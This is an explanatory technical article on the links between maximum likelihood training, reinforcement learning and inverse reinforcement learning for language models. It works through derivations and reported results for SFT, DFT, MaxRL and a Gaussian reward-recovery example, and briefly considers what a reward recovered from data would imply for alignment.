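# Maximum likelihood training as reward optimisation, and what a reward recovered from data means for alignment

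## What are likelihood training, reward optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning?

Maximum likelihood training is the standard way to fit a language model to text. Developers assemble a fixed dataset and adjust the model's parameters to make the examples in it as probable as possible under the model. They don't score the model's output or use a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a reward function assigns it a number (higher is better), and training shifts probability towards answers that score well. Many chat assistants have been trained with maximum likelihood first and then with reinforcement learning.

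Several groups of researchers have argued that one can rewrite likelihood training as the optimisation of a reward, and then work out that reward from the data or from the finished model. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Human judgements of quality are expensive to collect and text is plentiful, so a reward recovered from text would be useful. An auditor might also use it to learn something about a model's aims. To judge whether either hope is reasonable, we first need to define the sense in which likelihood training and reward optimisation are equivalent.

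### Likelihood training and two kinds of mismatch

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and likelihood training makes that sum as large as possible over the dataset. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers used more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same objective to a much smaller set of example answers to prompts.

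Write q(y) for the share of answer y in the data and p(y) for the probability the model gives it, for some fixed prompt. Likelihood training maximises

Σ q(y) log p(y).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, a measure of how badly p matches q, is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log p(y).

The first sum depends on the data alone, so no change to the model can affect it. The second is the likelihood objective. Maximising likelihood and minimising KL(q‖p) are therefore the same problem. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q, so a model flexible enough to match the data will match it at the optimum. (In practice most long answers occur once or never in a dataset, and the model has to generalise from similar ones.)

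KL(q‖p) is the forward KL divergence and KL(p‖q) is the reverse, and they penalise different mistakes. If 70% of the answers to a question in the data are A and 30% are B, a model that always answers A has an infinite forward KL, because it gives B no probability, but a reverse KL of only about 0.36. A model that answers A 60% of the time, B 25% and C, which never appears in the data, the other 15% has a forward KL of about 0.16 but an infinite reverse KL. This is why forward KL is called mode-covering and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

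One can estimate the forward KL's gradient using samples from a dataset, whereas the reverse KL needs samples from the model and a way to score them. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse KL because it is easy to sample from the model but hard to sample from an ideal distribution defined only by a reward.

### Writing as a series of decisions

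Defining a reward for writing requires describing writing as a series of decisions. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the state is the text so far, "The color of the sky". The model picks the token "is" as its action, and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", which completes the sentence. The model is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition is certain because adding a given token to a given text can have only one result, whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip.

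The example lacks a reward, because finishing a sentence doesn't produce a score the way finishing a game of Go produces a win or a loss. Sun and van der Schaar therefore treat text generation as a decision process with a missing reward, which people have to construct from data.

Suppose, though, that somebody has supplied a reward r(y) for each complete answer. The policy's expected reward is Σ p(y) r(y), the average score of the answers it gives. Policy gradient methods climb this quantity. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so

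∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so one can estimate it by sampling. The model produces some answers, the reward function scores them, and the training step adjusts the parameters to make each answer more probable in proportion to its score, or less probable if the score is negative. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which developers still use to train language models.

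If one answer scores higher than all the others, the policy that maximises expected reward alone gives that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, so the problem is not due to a bad reward or too little exploration. They cite examples from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective itself, and describes the usual penalties as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

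The counterweight that matters here is entropy regularisation. The entropy of a policy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and largest when it spreads its probability evenly. The regularised objective adds it to the reward with a weight λ, also called the temperature:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) + λ H(p).

Its optimum takes three lines to derive. Define a target distribution t(y) = exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Then r(y) = λ log t(y) + λ log Z. Putting this into J gives

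J(p) = λ log Z − λ KL(p‖t).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when p = t. So the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/λ). The divergence here is the reverse one, with the model as its first argument.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the same result one action at a time, where the exponent contains the action's reward plus the value of the state it leads to. They observe that every action has a nonzero probability. A larger λ makes the policy more uniform, and as λ goes to zero the policy converges to a true maximiser.

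### Two answers, 70 to 30

In the earlier example, the question is answered with A 70% of the time in the data and with B 30% of the time. Likelihood training maximises 0.7 log p(A) + 0.3 log p(B), which is highest when p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.3.

Instead of training the model on the dataset, we can give it a reward r equal to the logarithm of each answer's frequency, which is log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for A and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for B. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/λ), which here is the frequency raised to the power 1/λ.

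| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | about 84% | about 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At λ = 0.5, for instance, the frequencies are squared to 0.49 and 0.09, and A's share of the total is 0.49/0.58. The policy gradient shows how the model gets there. Let p be the current probability of A. The push on A's raw score is

p(1 − p) × (0.85 − λ log(p/(1 − p))),

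where 0.85 is the difference between the two rewards. With λ = 0 the push is positive for every p short of one, so training never stops before B has vanished. With λ = 1 the push reaches zero when the log-odds of A equal 0.85, which is 7 to 3.

So reward optimisation can reach exactly the same result as likelihood training, but here it needed a special reward and a particular λ. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the reward and returns the original frequencies, so whoever wrote the reward already had to know them. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) instead start from the data and search for a reward whose optimal policy makes that data most probable.

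The two methods also agree only on the endpoint. With this reward and λ = 1, J(p) equals −KL(p‖q), so maximising it minimises the reverse divergence, while likelihood training minimises the forward one. Both divergences are zero at 70/30. Real language models cannot represent the data exactly, so for them the two optima will generally differ.

### Learning from behaviour and from judgements

Likelihood training of a policy on recorded behaviour was earlier called behaviour cloning. ALVINN, an experimental self-driving system from 1988, used it to imitate human drivers, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, describe next-token prediction as an instance of it. Its known weakness is that the learner trains on states the demonstrator reached but must act in states it reaches itself, so one mistake makes others more likely. In the classical analysis, which Sun and van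 der Schaar reproduce, a cloned policy with error rate ε can make a number of mistakes that grows like T²ε over T steps, compared with Tε for a learner that trains on its own states with an expert correcting it. It is less clear how far this applies to text. Zeng and colleagues cite later work in which the guarantees do not weaken over long sequences if training minimises the loss exactly, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

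In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. One motive is to teach a machine a skill that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify. Another is to predict behaviour. Cao and colleagues argue that an imitation of what agents do now is of limited help once their circumstances change, while knowledge of their actual rewards would let one forecast what they will do next. IRL is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a constant reward, under which every action is optimal.

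Maximum entropy IRL is the version of IRL that matters most for language models. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the formula derived above with λ = 1. They choose the reward that maximises the likelihood of the observed paths. Their data covered over 100,000 miles of travel by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their reward was a weighted sum of 22 road features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy term lets the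 model treat a driver's departures from the best route as random mistakes. They also show that the simple exponential form is exact when transitions are certain, as they are in text.

This procedure has combined likelihood and reward since 2008. Unlike in the 70/30 example, the fit could have failed, because twenty-two weights had to account for thousands of trips. A reward that can take any value for any answer can reproduce any set of non-zero frequencies.

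In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model so that the probability of preferring y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), and optimise the language model against it with a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the SFT model. This penalty is a KL divergence and replaces the entropy bonus in the earlier objective. The optimal policy is then the reference model's probability times exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one, where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference is uniform, this reduces to the earlier formula. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a kind of IRL, since it too infers a reward from what people do. Unlike demonstrations, though, the comparisons in RLHF show which of two answers people consider worse.

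In this literature, "unlabelled" data has no scores or preferences attached to its outputs, so a set of prompts with expert answers is unlabelled. Benechehab and colleagues use the word this way when they ask whether one can learn a reward from unlabelled data. Their datasets pair inputs with outputs, and ordinary machine learning usage would call those outputs labels.

### Three claims

Discussions of this subject conflate three claims that need separate support. The most modest is that the two procedures share a formula. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), for example, argues that under standard assumptions the SFT objective is equivalent to an objective from IRL. Checking the algebra can settle such a claim, but a correct equation may still explain little. Korbak and colleagues said that describing RLHF's KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

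A further claim is that the data determines a reward, meaning that one can work out from the text what its writers were trying to achieve. Li and colleagues come close to making this claim when they write that a generalist reward model is already latent in any language model trained on next-token prediction. Getting from the formula to a reward requires assuming that the writers chose their words with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). The 70/30 split is compatible with that assumption, but also with 70% of the writers believing one thing and 30% another.

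The claim that matters most for safety is that the model pursues the reward, meaning that it acts in order to get a high score. The other two claims do not imply this. For example, a coin weighted to land heads 70% of the time is an optimal policy for the log-frequency reward at λ = 1, but the coin is not trying to land heads. Evidence of pursuit would have to come from the model's behaviour, for instance whether it finds another way to get the same reward when the usual one is blocked.

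## Is likelihood training already a kind of policy gradient?

In the 70/30 example, reinforcement learning reproduced the likelihood result only because the reward was built from the data's own frequencies. Several recent papers argue that the two methods are more closely related, and that an ordinary SFT step is already a policy gradient step even when nobody has supplied a reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. It uses importance sampling, which computes an average over one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions.

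### The identity

With q for the data and p for the model, as before, likelihood training follows a gradient averaged over the data:

Σ q(y) ∇ log p(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y) gives

Σ p(y) × [q(y)/p(y)] × ∇ log p(y).

This is an average over the model's own answers in the form of the policy gradient, Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y), with r(y) = q(y)/p(y). SFT datasets usually hold one answer y* per prompt. In that case q is 1 on y* and 0 elsewhere, so the reward is 1/p(y*) for y* and 0 for every other answer. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from samples that match the demonstration exactly.

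The algebra is correct, as the example with 70/30 data shows. When the model is at 50/50, the rewards are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so training pushes it towards A. When the model reaches 70/30, both rewards equal 1, and equal rewards don't push it either way.

But this "reward" depends on the current policy as well as on the answer, so it changes after every update. Its expected value is p(y*) × 1/p(y*) = 1 for any policy, so training never increases it, and differentiating the whole expression, including the 1/p, gives a gradient of zero. To recover SFT, one has to compute the reward at the current policy, hold it fixed while taking a step, and then compute it again. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) likewise notes that SFT and the policy-gradient form have the same expected gradient, but that this gradient does not come from differentiating an expected reward.

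The reward also grows without limit as the dataset answer becomes less probable. If the model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and a reward of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Wu and colleagues argue that this term causes many of SFT's problems, because it produces excessively large gradients and unstable training, and leads the model to overfit rare exact matches.

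That diagnosis is only partly right. A trainer who sampled answers from the model until y* appeared would get a useless estimate, almost always zero and very rarely enormous. SFT avoids this problem because it reads y* from the dataset. Li, He and colleagues note that the 1/p cancels against the probability of sampling the answer, and that the gradient on the model's raw scores stays bounded. For a dataset token with probability p, the upward push on its score is 1 − p, which never exceeds one. The diagnosis is right only in that SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

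Even at a single point in training, the reward is not unique, because subtracting the same number from the reward of every answer leaves the policy gradient unchanged. SFT with one answer per prompt can therefore be described as giving y* a reward of 1/p(y*) and every other answer 0, or as giving y* a reward of 1/p(y*) − 1 and every other answer −1. The training is the same whether wrong answers are described as getting no reward or a penalty.

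Developers compute the loss token by token, and even after the rewriting, the text before each token comes from the dataset rather than from the model. Li, He and colleagues point out that averaging over the model's own next tokens doesn't change this. The source of the preceding text is one reason why the resulting models differ.

### Why a fixed reward cannot replace it

A reward that stays the same throughout training cannot make one particular split of probability among several answers the only optimal policy. If one answer scores highest, the optimal policy gives only that answer, as before. If several answers tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal, including giving all of it to one.

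Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a 70/30 policy can be optimal only when A and B have equal rewards, and then 50/50 and 100/0 are just as good. No fixed reward, then, has a spread-out distribution as its only optimum. To get one, the reward must depend on the policy, as it does in the identity, or the objective must include a nonlinear term, such as the entropy bonus.

When the data contain only one answer y* per prompt, a fixed reward of 1 for reproducing y* and 0 for anything else has the same optimum as likelihood training, p(y*) = 1. The two objectives still weight prompts differently when a model cannot reproduce every answer. Likelihood training maximises the sum of log p(y*) over the prompts, whereas maximising expected reward maximises the sum of p(y*). Raising p(y*) from 0.001 to 0.01 on one prompt therefore increases the log-likelihood as much as raising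 it from 0.1 to 1 on another, but increases the expected reward only a hundredth as much.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues proposed removing the 1/p with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). DFT multiplies the loss on the dataset answer by the model's probability for it and treats the multiplier as a constant when differentiating. Since ∇ log p = ∇p/p, the multiplier cancels the 1/p and leaves ∇p(y*), which is the policy gradient for the fixed exact-match reward.

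Weighting whole answers by their probability fails because those probabilities are so small that the loss carries almost no signal. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, it left the average score on five mathematics benchmarks at 15.75%, against 15.92% before training. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability, and this version reached 31.58%. But it has a different objective. It maximises the number of tokens the model would be expected to guess correctly if it always saw the dataset's preceding text, so the reinforcement learning argument does not quite justify it.

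The gains are large all the same. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and averaged 16 attempts at each test problem:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92% | 18.01% | 31.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25% | 23.62% | 37.15% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64% | 9.82% | 18.15% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 6.33% | 11.02% |
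| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19% | 3.24% | 4.65% |

On some tests, SFT lowered accuracy and DFT did not. The 1.5B Qwen model scored 15.88% on olympiad problems before fine-tuning, 12.63% after SFT and 27.08% after DFT. Li, He and colleagues later repeated the comparison on that model with three random seeds. They trained small add-on matrices for the SFT baseline, and got averages of 15.4% for SFT and 32.3% for DFT.

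For a token with probability p, the push on its raw score is 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under DFT. At p = 0.9 the two are nearly the same, 0.10 and 0.09. At p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so DFT has little effect on tokens the model considers unlikely. This helps when those tokens are interchangeable wording but hurts when they are facts the model has yet to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

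DFT also has the linearity problem. If the data continue a phrase one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, the token version does best by always choosing the more common continuation. Wu and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in token probabilities on the training set. SFT raised the probabilities fairly evenly, mostly at the low end. DFT moved them towards both extremes, and the tokens it pushed to the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

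Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT could be unstable. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. SFT raised its average on three medical benchmarks from 31.38% to 33.37%, while DFT lowered it to 29.19% and moved the model far from its starting point. They attribute the instability to a feedback loop. DFT gives more weight to examples that are already probable under the model, which makes them more probable still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

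The remedy, anchored SFT, adds a penalty, weighted at 0.05, on the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. It reached 42.03% on the medical tests. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT gave 30.95%, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the gain. On mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B and 100,000 examples, the averages were 19.15% for SFT, 26.04% for DFT and 30.50% for anchored SFT.

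The evidence for the feedback loop is mixed. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT recovered to 38.06% and overtook SFT at 35.71%, although a longer run should have given the drift more time to do damage. With 30,000 mathematics examples, plain DFT scored slightly higher than the anchored version, 27.66% to 27.18%. The anchored version's penalty is a forward divergence, so minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood training on the original model's next-token probabilities. DFT, which removed the logarithm from SFT to make it more like reinforcement learning, therefore needed a likelihood term to keep it stable.

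### Filtered data and a lower bound

There is a different route from SFT to reinforcement learning, and it uses a fixed reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the way people usually build SFT datasets. They collect many answers and keep the good ones. Let g(y) be the probability of answer y in the unfiltered collection, and let R(y) be 1 if the filter keeps y and 0 if it doesn't. The share of answers it keeps is c = Σ g(y) R(y). A policy's expected reward is

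J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) = Σ g(y) R(y) × p(y)/g(y).

Zhu and colleagues set out the next step. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting u = p(y)/g(y) gives

J(p) ≥ Σ g(y) R(y) × [1 + log p(y) − log g(y)].

Only log p(y) depends on the model, and its contribution is c times the average log-likelihood of the answers that passed the filter. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward.

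The bound loosens as the model p moves away from g, the source of the data. When p = g, the bound is exact and its gradient equals the policy gradient, so the first SFT step is a reinforcement learning step. If the filter keeps one answer in five and the model comes to match the kept answers perfectly, every answer it gives is good and its expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or about 0.52. With a more selective filter that keeps one answer in a hundred, the bound is looser still, at about 0.06.

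Likelihood training requires a model to cover every answer that passed the filter, but maximising expected reward does not. If a model drops one of two good answers and always gives the other, its expected reward is still 1, while the bound falls to minus infinity. Covering every answer does not lower the reward of a model flexible enough to match the kept answers. A more limited model may use capacity to reproduce every kind of acceptable answer when one kind would do.

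Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the weight is the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's, clipped using values of 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Wu and colleagues found that DFT beat this method by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four of five models and lost by 2.45 points on the fifth. Zhu and colleagues show that DFT also fits the framework. Its whole-answer form gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model's probabilities vary across the demonstrations, but the bound loosens again as those probabilities grow more uneven.

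All the information about quality in this derivation comes from the people or programs that filtered the answers. If they discarded nothing, R is 1 for every answer in the collection, c is 1, and the bound reduces to 1 − KL(g‖p). SFT still maximises this bound, but the reward ranks no text in the collection above any other. The same is true of raw pretraining text, apart from whatever selection went into compiling it.

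### Reinforcement learning as likelihood training

If the filtered answers come from the current model, the bound is exact and the two procedures coincide. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows this for a model that learns from its own valid solutions. Suppose K of the model's N answers are correct. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, adds up ∇ log p(y) over the correct answers and divides by N. SFT on the correct answers adds up the same terms and divides by K. The two updates therefore point in the same direction, and the REINFORCE update is K/N times as long as the SFT update.

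For a single prompt that factor only changes the step size. Across many prompts it changes what training optimises, because K is large for easy prompts and small for hard ones. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built a method, MaxRL, on this observation. Let s be the model's success rate on a prompt, the total probability of all its correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of s over prompts. They maximise the average of log s, which is the log-likelihood of being correct. Its gradient is

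∇ log s = (1/s) ∇s = Σ [p(y)/s] ∇ log p(y), summed over correct answers.

p(y)/s is the probability of y among the model's correct answers, so this is exactly the SFT gradient on those answers. In practice, the only change to REINFORCE is dividing by K instead of N.

Sampling only N answers gives an approximation, and Tajwar and colleagues work out what it approximates. The logarithm has the expansion

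log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …,

in which (1 − s)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. The first term alone gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Dividing by K, with no update when K is zero, gives on average the exact gradient of the first N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective itself closer to likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise.

The methods weight improvements in s differently depending on the prompt's difficulty. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in the idealised case of unlimited samples its weight is 1/√(s(1 − s)).

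| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Unlike maximum likelihood, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts the model already gets right almost every time. Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL matched or beat the standard methods in every setting they tested. On mathematical reasoning, it used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct one.

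However, "likelihood" in MaxRL means the probability that the model's answer satisfies a checker, whatever its wording, whereas in SFT it means the probability of a particular text that somebody wrote. Without the checker, MaxRL would have no successes to train on.

### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, extend the idea to the whole of a model's training. Pretraining and SFT already use likelihood, so reinforcement learning is the only stage that needs converting. Take any reward that is never negative, freeze a copy of the model with probabilities p₀, and let m = Σ p₀(y) r(y) be its mean reward on a prompt. Then define a target distribution

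h(y) = p₀(y) r(y)/m.

Likelihood training on samples from h, with the prompt weighted by m, has the gradient

m Σ h(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ p₀(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y).

When p = p₀, this is the policy gradient. If rewards are 0 or 1, h is the distribution of the model's correct answers, and dropping the weight m gives MaxRL.

Every stage can then use the same loss, a weighted sum of −log p over tokens. In pretraining, all tokens have weight 1. In SFT, answer tokens have weight 1 and prompt tokens have weight 0. In reinforcement learning, tokens in a correct answer have weight 1/(estimated success rate) and tokens in a wrong answer have weight 0. However, Song and colleagues note that the clipping, probability ratios and KL penalties in GRPO and PPO (another common policy gradient algorithm) need not fit this form. If the samples come from an older copy of the model, the loss is still a likelihood, but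 its gradient no longer matches the current model's policy gradient.

To test what a single loss makes possible, they compared two training schedules on a model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text. The task was a logic puzzle in which several people live on different floors of a tower and the model has to work out from clues who lives where. A corpus of 510 million tokens contained worked solutions, and reinforcement learning introduced combinations of clues that the corpus lacked. The conventional schedule trained on general text, then on worked solutions, and then with reinforcement learning. The unified schedule mixed the solutions into roughly the last fifth of pretraining and again into reinforcement learning. Both used MaxRL and the same number of reinforcement learning updates.

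Before reinforcement learning, the models compared as follows. The middle column gives the range over five mixtures.

| | General text only | Unified | Staged, most accurate after RL | Staged, best retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out general text (lower is better) | 2.537 | 2.537–2.540 | 12.356 | 4.135 |
| Average on five general benchmarks | 42.4% | 41.9–42.4% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Puzzles like those in the corpus | 0% | 0.9–52.0% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
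| Puzzles with new combinations of clues | 0% | 0.1–1.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The staged models were better at puzzles at this point, but had forgotten much of their earlier training. After reinforcement learning, the best staged model solved 24.5% of the new puzzles with 8 or 9 people and 16.9% of those with 10 or 11. The best unified models beat it on both groups and on puzzles with 12 people, a size neither kind of model had trained on. When Song and colleagues compared models by total computation, the staged models were still more accurate at intermediate budgets.

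This is good evidence for mixing data, at least in small models. It does little to show whether likelihood training and reinforcement learning are the same thing, because both schedules used the same loss and differed only in when the model saw which text. The comparison also somewhat favours the unified schedule, since its best result was the best of 25 combinations of mixtures, while the best staged result was the best of six configurations. The single loss was not essential either, since averaging each source's loss separately and adding the two with a fixed coefficient often did better on the puzzles with 10 or 11 people, though the best coefficient varied.

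A further experiment compared MaxRL and REINFORCE on a model with 760 million parameters. The two methods fit the same distribution of correct answers for each prompt but weight the prompts differently. With 2% of other text mixed into the mathematical training data, REINFORCE solved 24.8% of test problems on a single attempt and MaxRL solved 24.0%. Given 32 attempts per problem, MaxRL solved 69.6% and REINFORCE 67.7%. MaxRL did better on repeated attempts in all six settings that Song and colleagues tried. So two procedures can share a likelihood formula and still produce measurably different models.

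### What a rewriting in both directions shows

The identity at the start of this section is an instance of something much more general. Let F be any differentiable function of the model's output probabilities. By the chain rule,

∇F = Σ (∂F/∂p(y)) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) × (∂F/∂p(y)) × ∇ log p(y).

Every such objective therefore has a gradient in policy gradient form, with ∂F/∂p(y) as the reward. This reward is q(y)/p(y) for log-likelihood, and −q(y)/p(y) for a procedure that makes a model forget a text by lowering its log-likelihood. So the fact that SFT can be written as a policy gradient is not evidence that it has a special connection with rewards, still less that a model trained this way wants something. The lower bound is a more substantial claim because its reward is fixed, but somebody has to supply that reward by filtering.

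The rewritings have helped researchers find better algorithms because they make the weights of different methods easy to compare. Oddly, the two best-known results make opposite changes. DFT removes a factor of one over a probability from SFT, and MaxRL introduces one into reinforcement learning. Both report large gains on mathematics.

The most likely explanation is that the two probabilities measure different things. In SFT, it is the probability of one particular wording. Li, He and colleagues observe that a low value may mean that the example contains something new and valuable, that the model gives more probability to another good wording, or that the example is wrong. MaxRL instead uses the model's success rate on the whole problem. The checker has already accepted the answers that count as successes, so the extra weight goes to rare successes and never to mistakes in the data. Whether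 a factor of 1/p helps or harms therefore depends on how reliable the training examples are, and neither the likelihood formula nor the policy gradient formula contains that information.

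## Can a reward be chosen so that optimising it reproduces the maximum likelihood model?

Benechehab and colleagues, who search for a reward instead of building one from known frequencies, set up the search as an optimisation problem with two levels. The inner level trains a model on a given reward plus an entropy bonus. The outer level picks the reward whose trained model makes the data most probable:

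maximise over r the average of log p_r(y|x),

where p_r is the model that maximises the average of r(ŷ, y) + λH(p).

Here x is an input, y is the output recorded for it in the data, and ŷ is a sample from the model. This kind of problem is called bilevel. The reward scores the sample by comparing it with the recorded output, so it can't score an answer to a new question unless somebody supplies the true answer.

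Whatever reward the outer level selects, the inner level returns a model from the same family that likelihood training searches. The target of likelihood training is the model in that family with the highest likelihood on the training data, so the two-level method can match that likelihood but not exceed it.

A reward that achieves the tie always exists, provided the reward can take any form. As with the log-frequency reward in the 70/30 example, we can set the reward for a sample ŷ to λ log p_ML(ŷ|x), where p_ML is the maximum likelihood model. Optimising this reward reproduces the maximum likelihood model, but we must already have that model to write the reward down. The two-level problem is only interesting if we can find the reward some other way, or if the reward is restricted to a form that might not fit the data.

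### The Gaussian solution

Benechehab and colleagues solve the problem exactly for Gaussian data and a reward of −(ŷ − y)ᵀU(ŷ − y), a negative squared distance in which the matrix U weights each kind of error. In one dimension, U is a single number u and the derivation is short.

Suppose that, for a given input, the recorded outputs have mean m and variance σ², and the model is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The sample and the recorded output vary independently, so the average of (ŷ − y)² is (a − m)² + b + σ². The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log(2πeb). The inner objective is therefore

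−u[(a − m)² + b + σ²] + (λ/2) log(2πeb).

The best mean is a = m, whatever u is. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −u + λ/(2b) = 0, so b = λ/(2u). At the outer level, the Gaussian that gives the data the highest likelihood is the one with variance σ², and this requires

u* = λ/(2σ²).

In several dimensions, the same argument gives U* = (λ/2)Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs given the input. With a data variance of 4 and λ = 1, u* is 1/8. Other values of u give worse models:

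| u | Variance of the trained model | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 8 | 2.21 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2.11 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.57 |

The last row is the ordinary squared distance. It produces a model that predicts outputs about 0.7 from the mean, when they typically fall about 2 from it. This overconfidence greatly lowers the likelihood.

But only the ratio of u to λ matters, so keeping u = 1 and raising λ to 8 also gives a variance of 4. Learning the reward in one dimension is therefore equivalent to choosing the temperature. The same holds in several dimensions whenever U is a multiple of the identity matrix.

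Benechehab and colleagues interpret U* as a Mahalanobis distance, which measures errors relative to the spread of the data. The noisier an output is, the less the reward penalises errors in it. A low weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an output is unimportant. A careful driver with a faulty speedometer would produce noisy speeds, and the formula would give speed a low weight even though the driver cares about it.

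The reward also stops being unique when the model is simpler than the data allows. If the model must use the same variance in every direction, only the sum of U's diagonal entries affects the result. With λ = 1 and two outputs that each have variance 4, diagonal entries of 0.125 and 0.125 give the same trained model as 0.2 and 0.05. The second reward penalises errors in one output four times as heavily as errors in the other, but we cannot tell the two rewards apart from the data or the trained model.

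### What does the reward add to the density?

Averaging the optimal reward over the recorded outputs for a given input gives

−(λ/2σ²)[(ŷ − m)² + σ²] = λ log q(ŷ) + constant,

because the logarithm of the Gaussian density q is −(ŷ − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The inner level therefore maximises −λKL(p‖q) up to a constant, by the same algebra as for the log-frequency reward. Benechehab and colleagues prove the same result in several dimensions. The outer level minimises the forward divergence and the inner level ends up minimising the reverse one.

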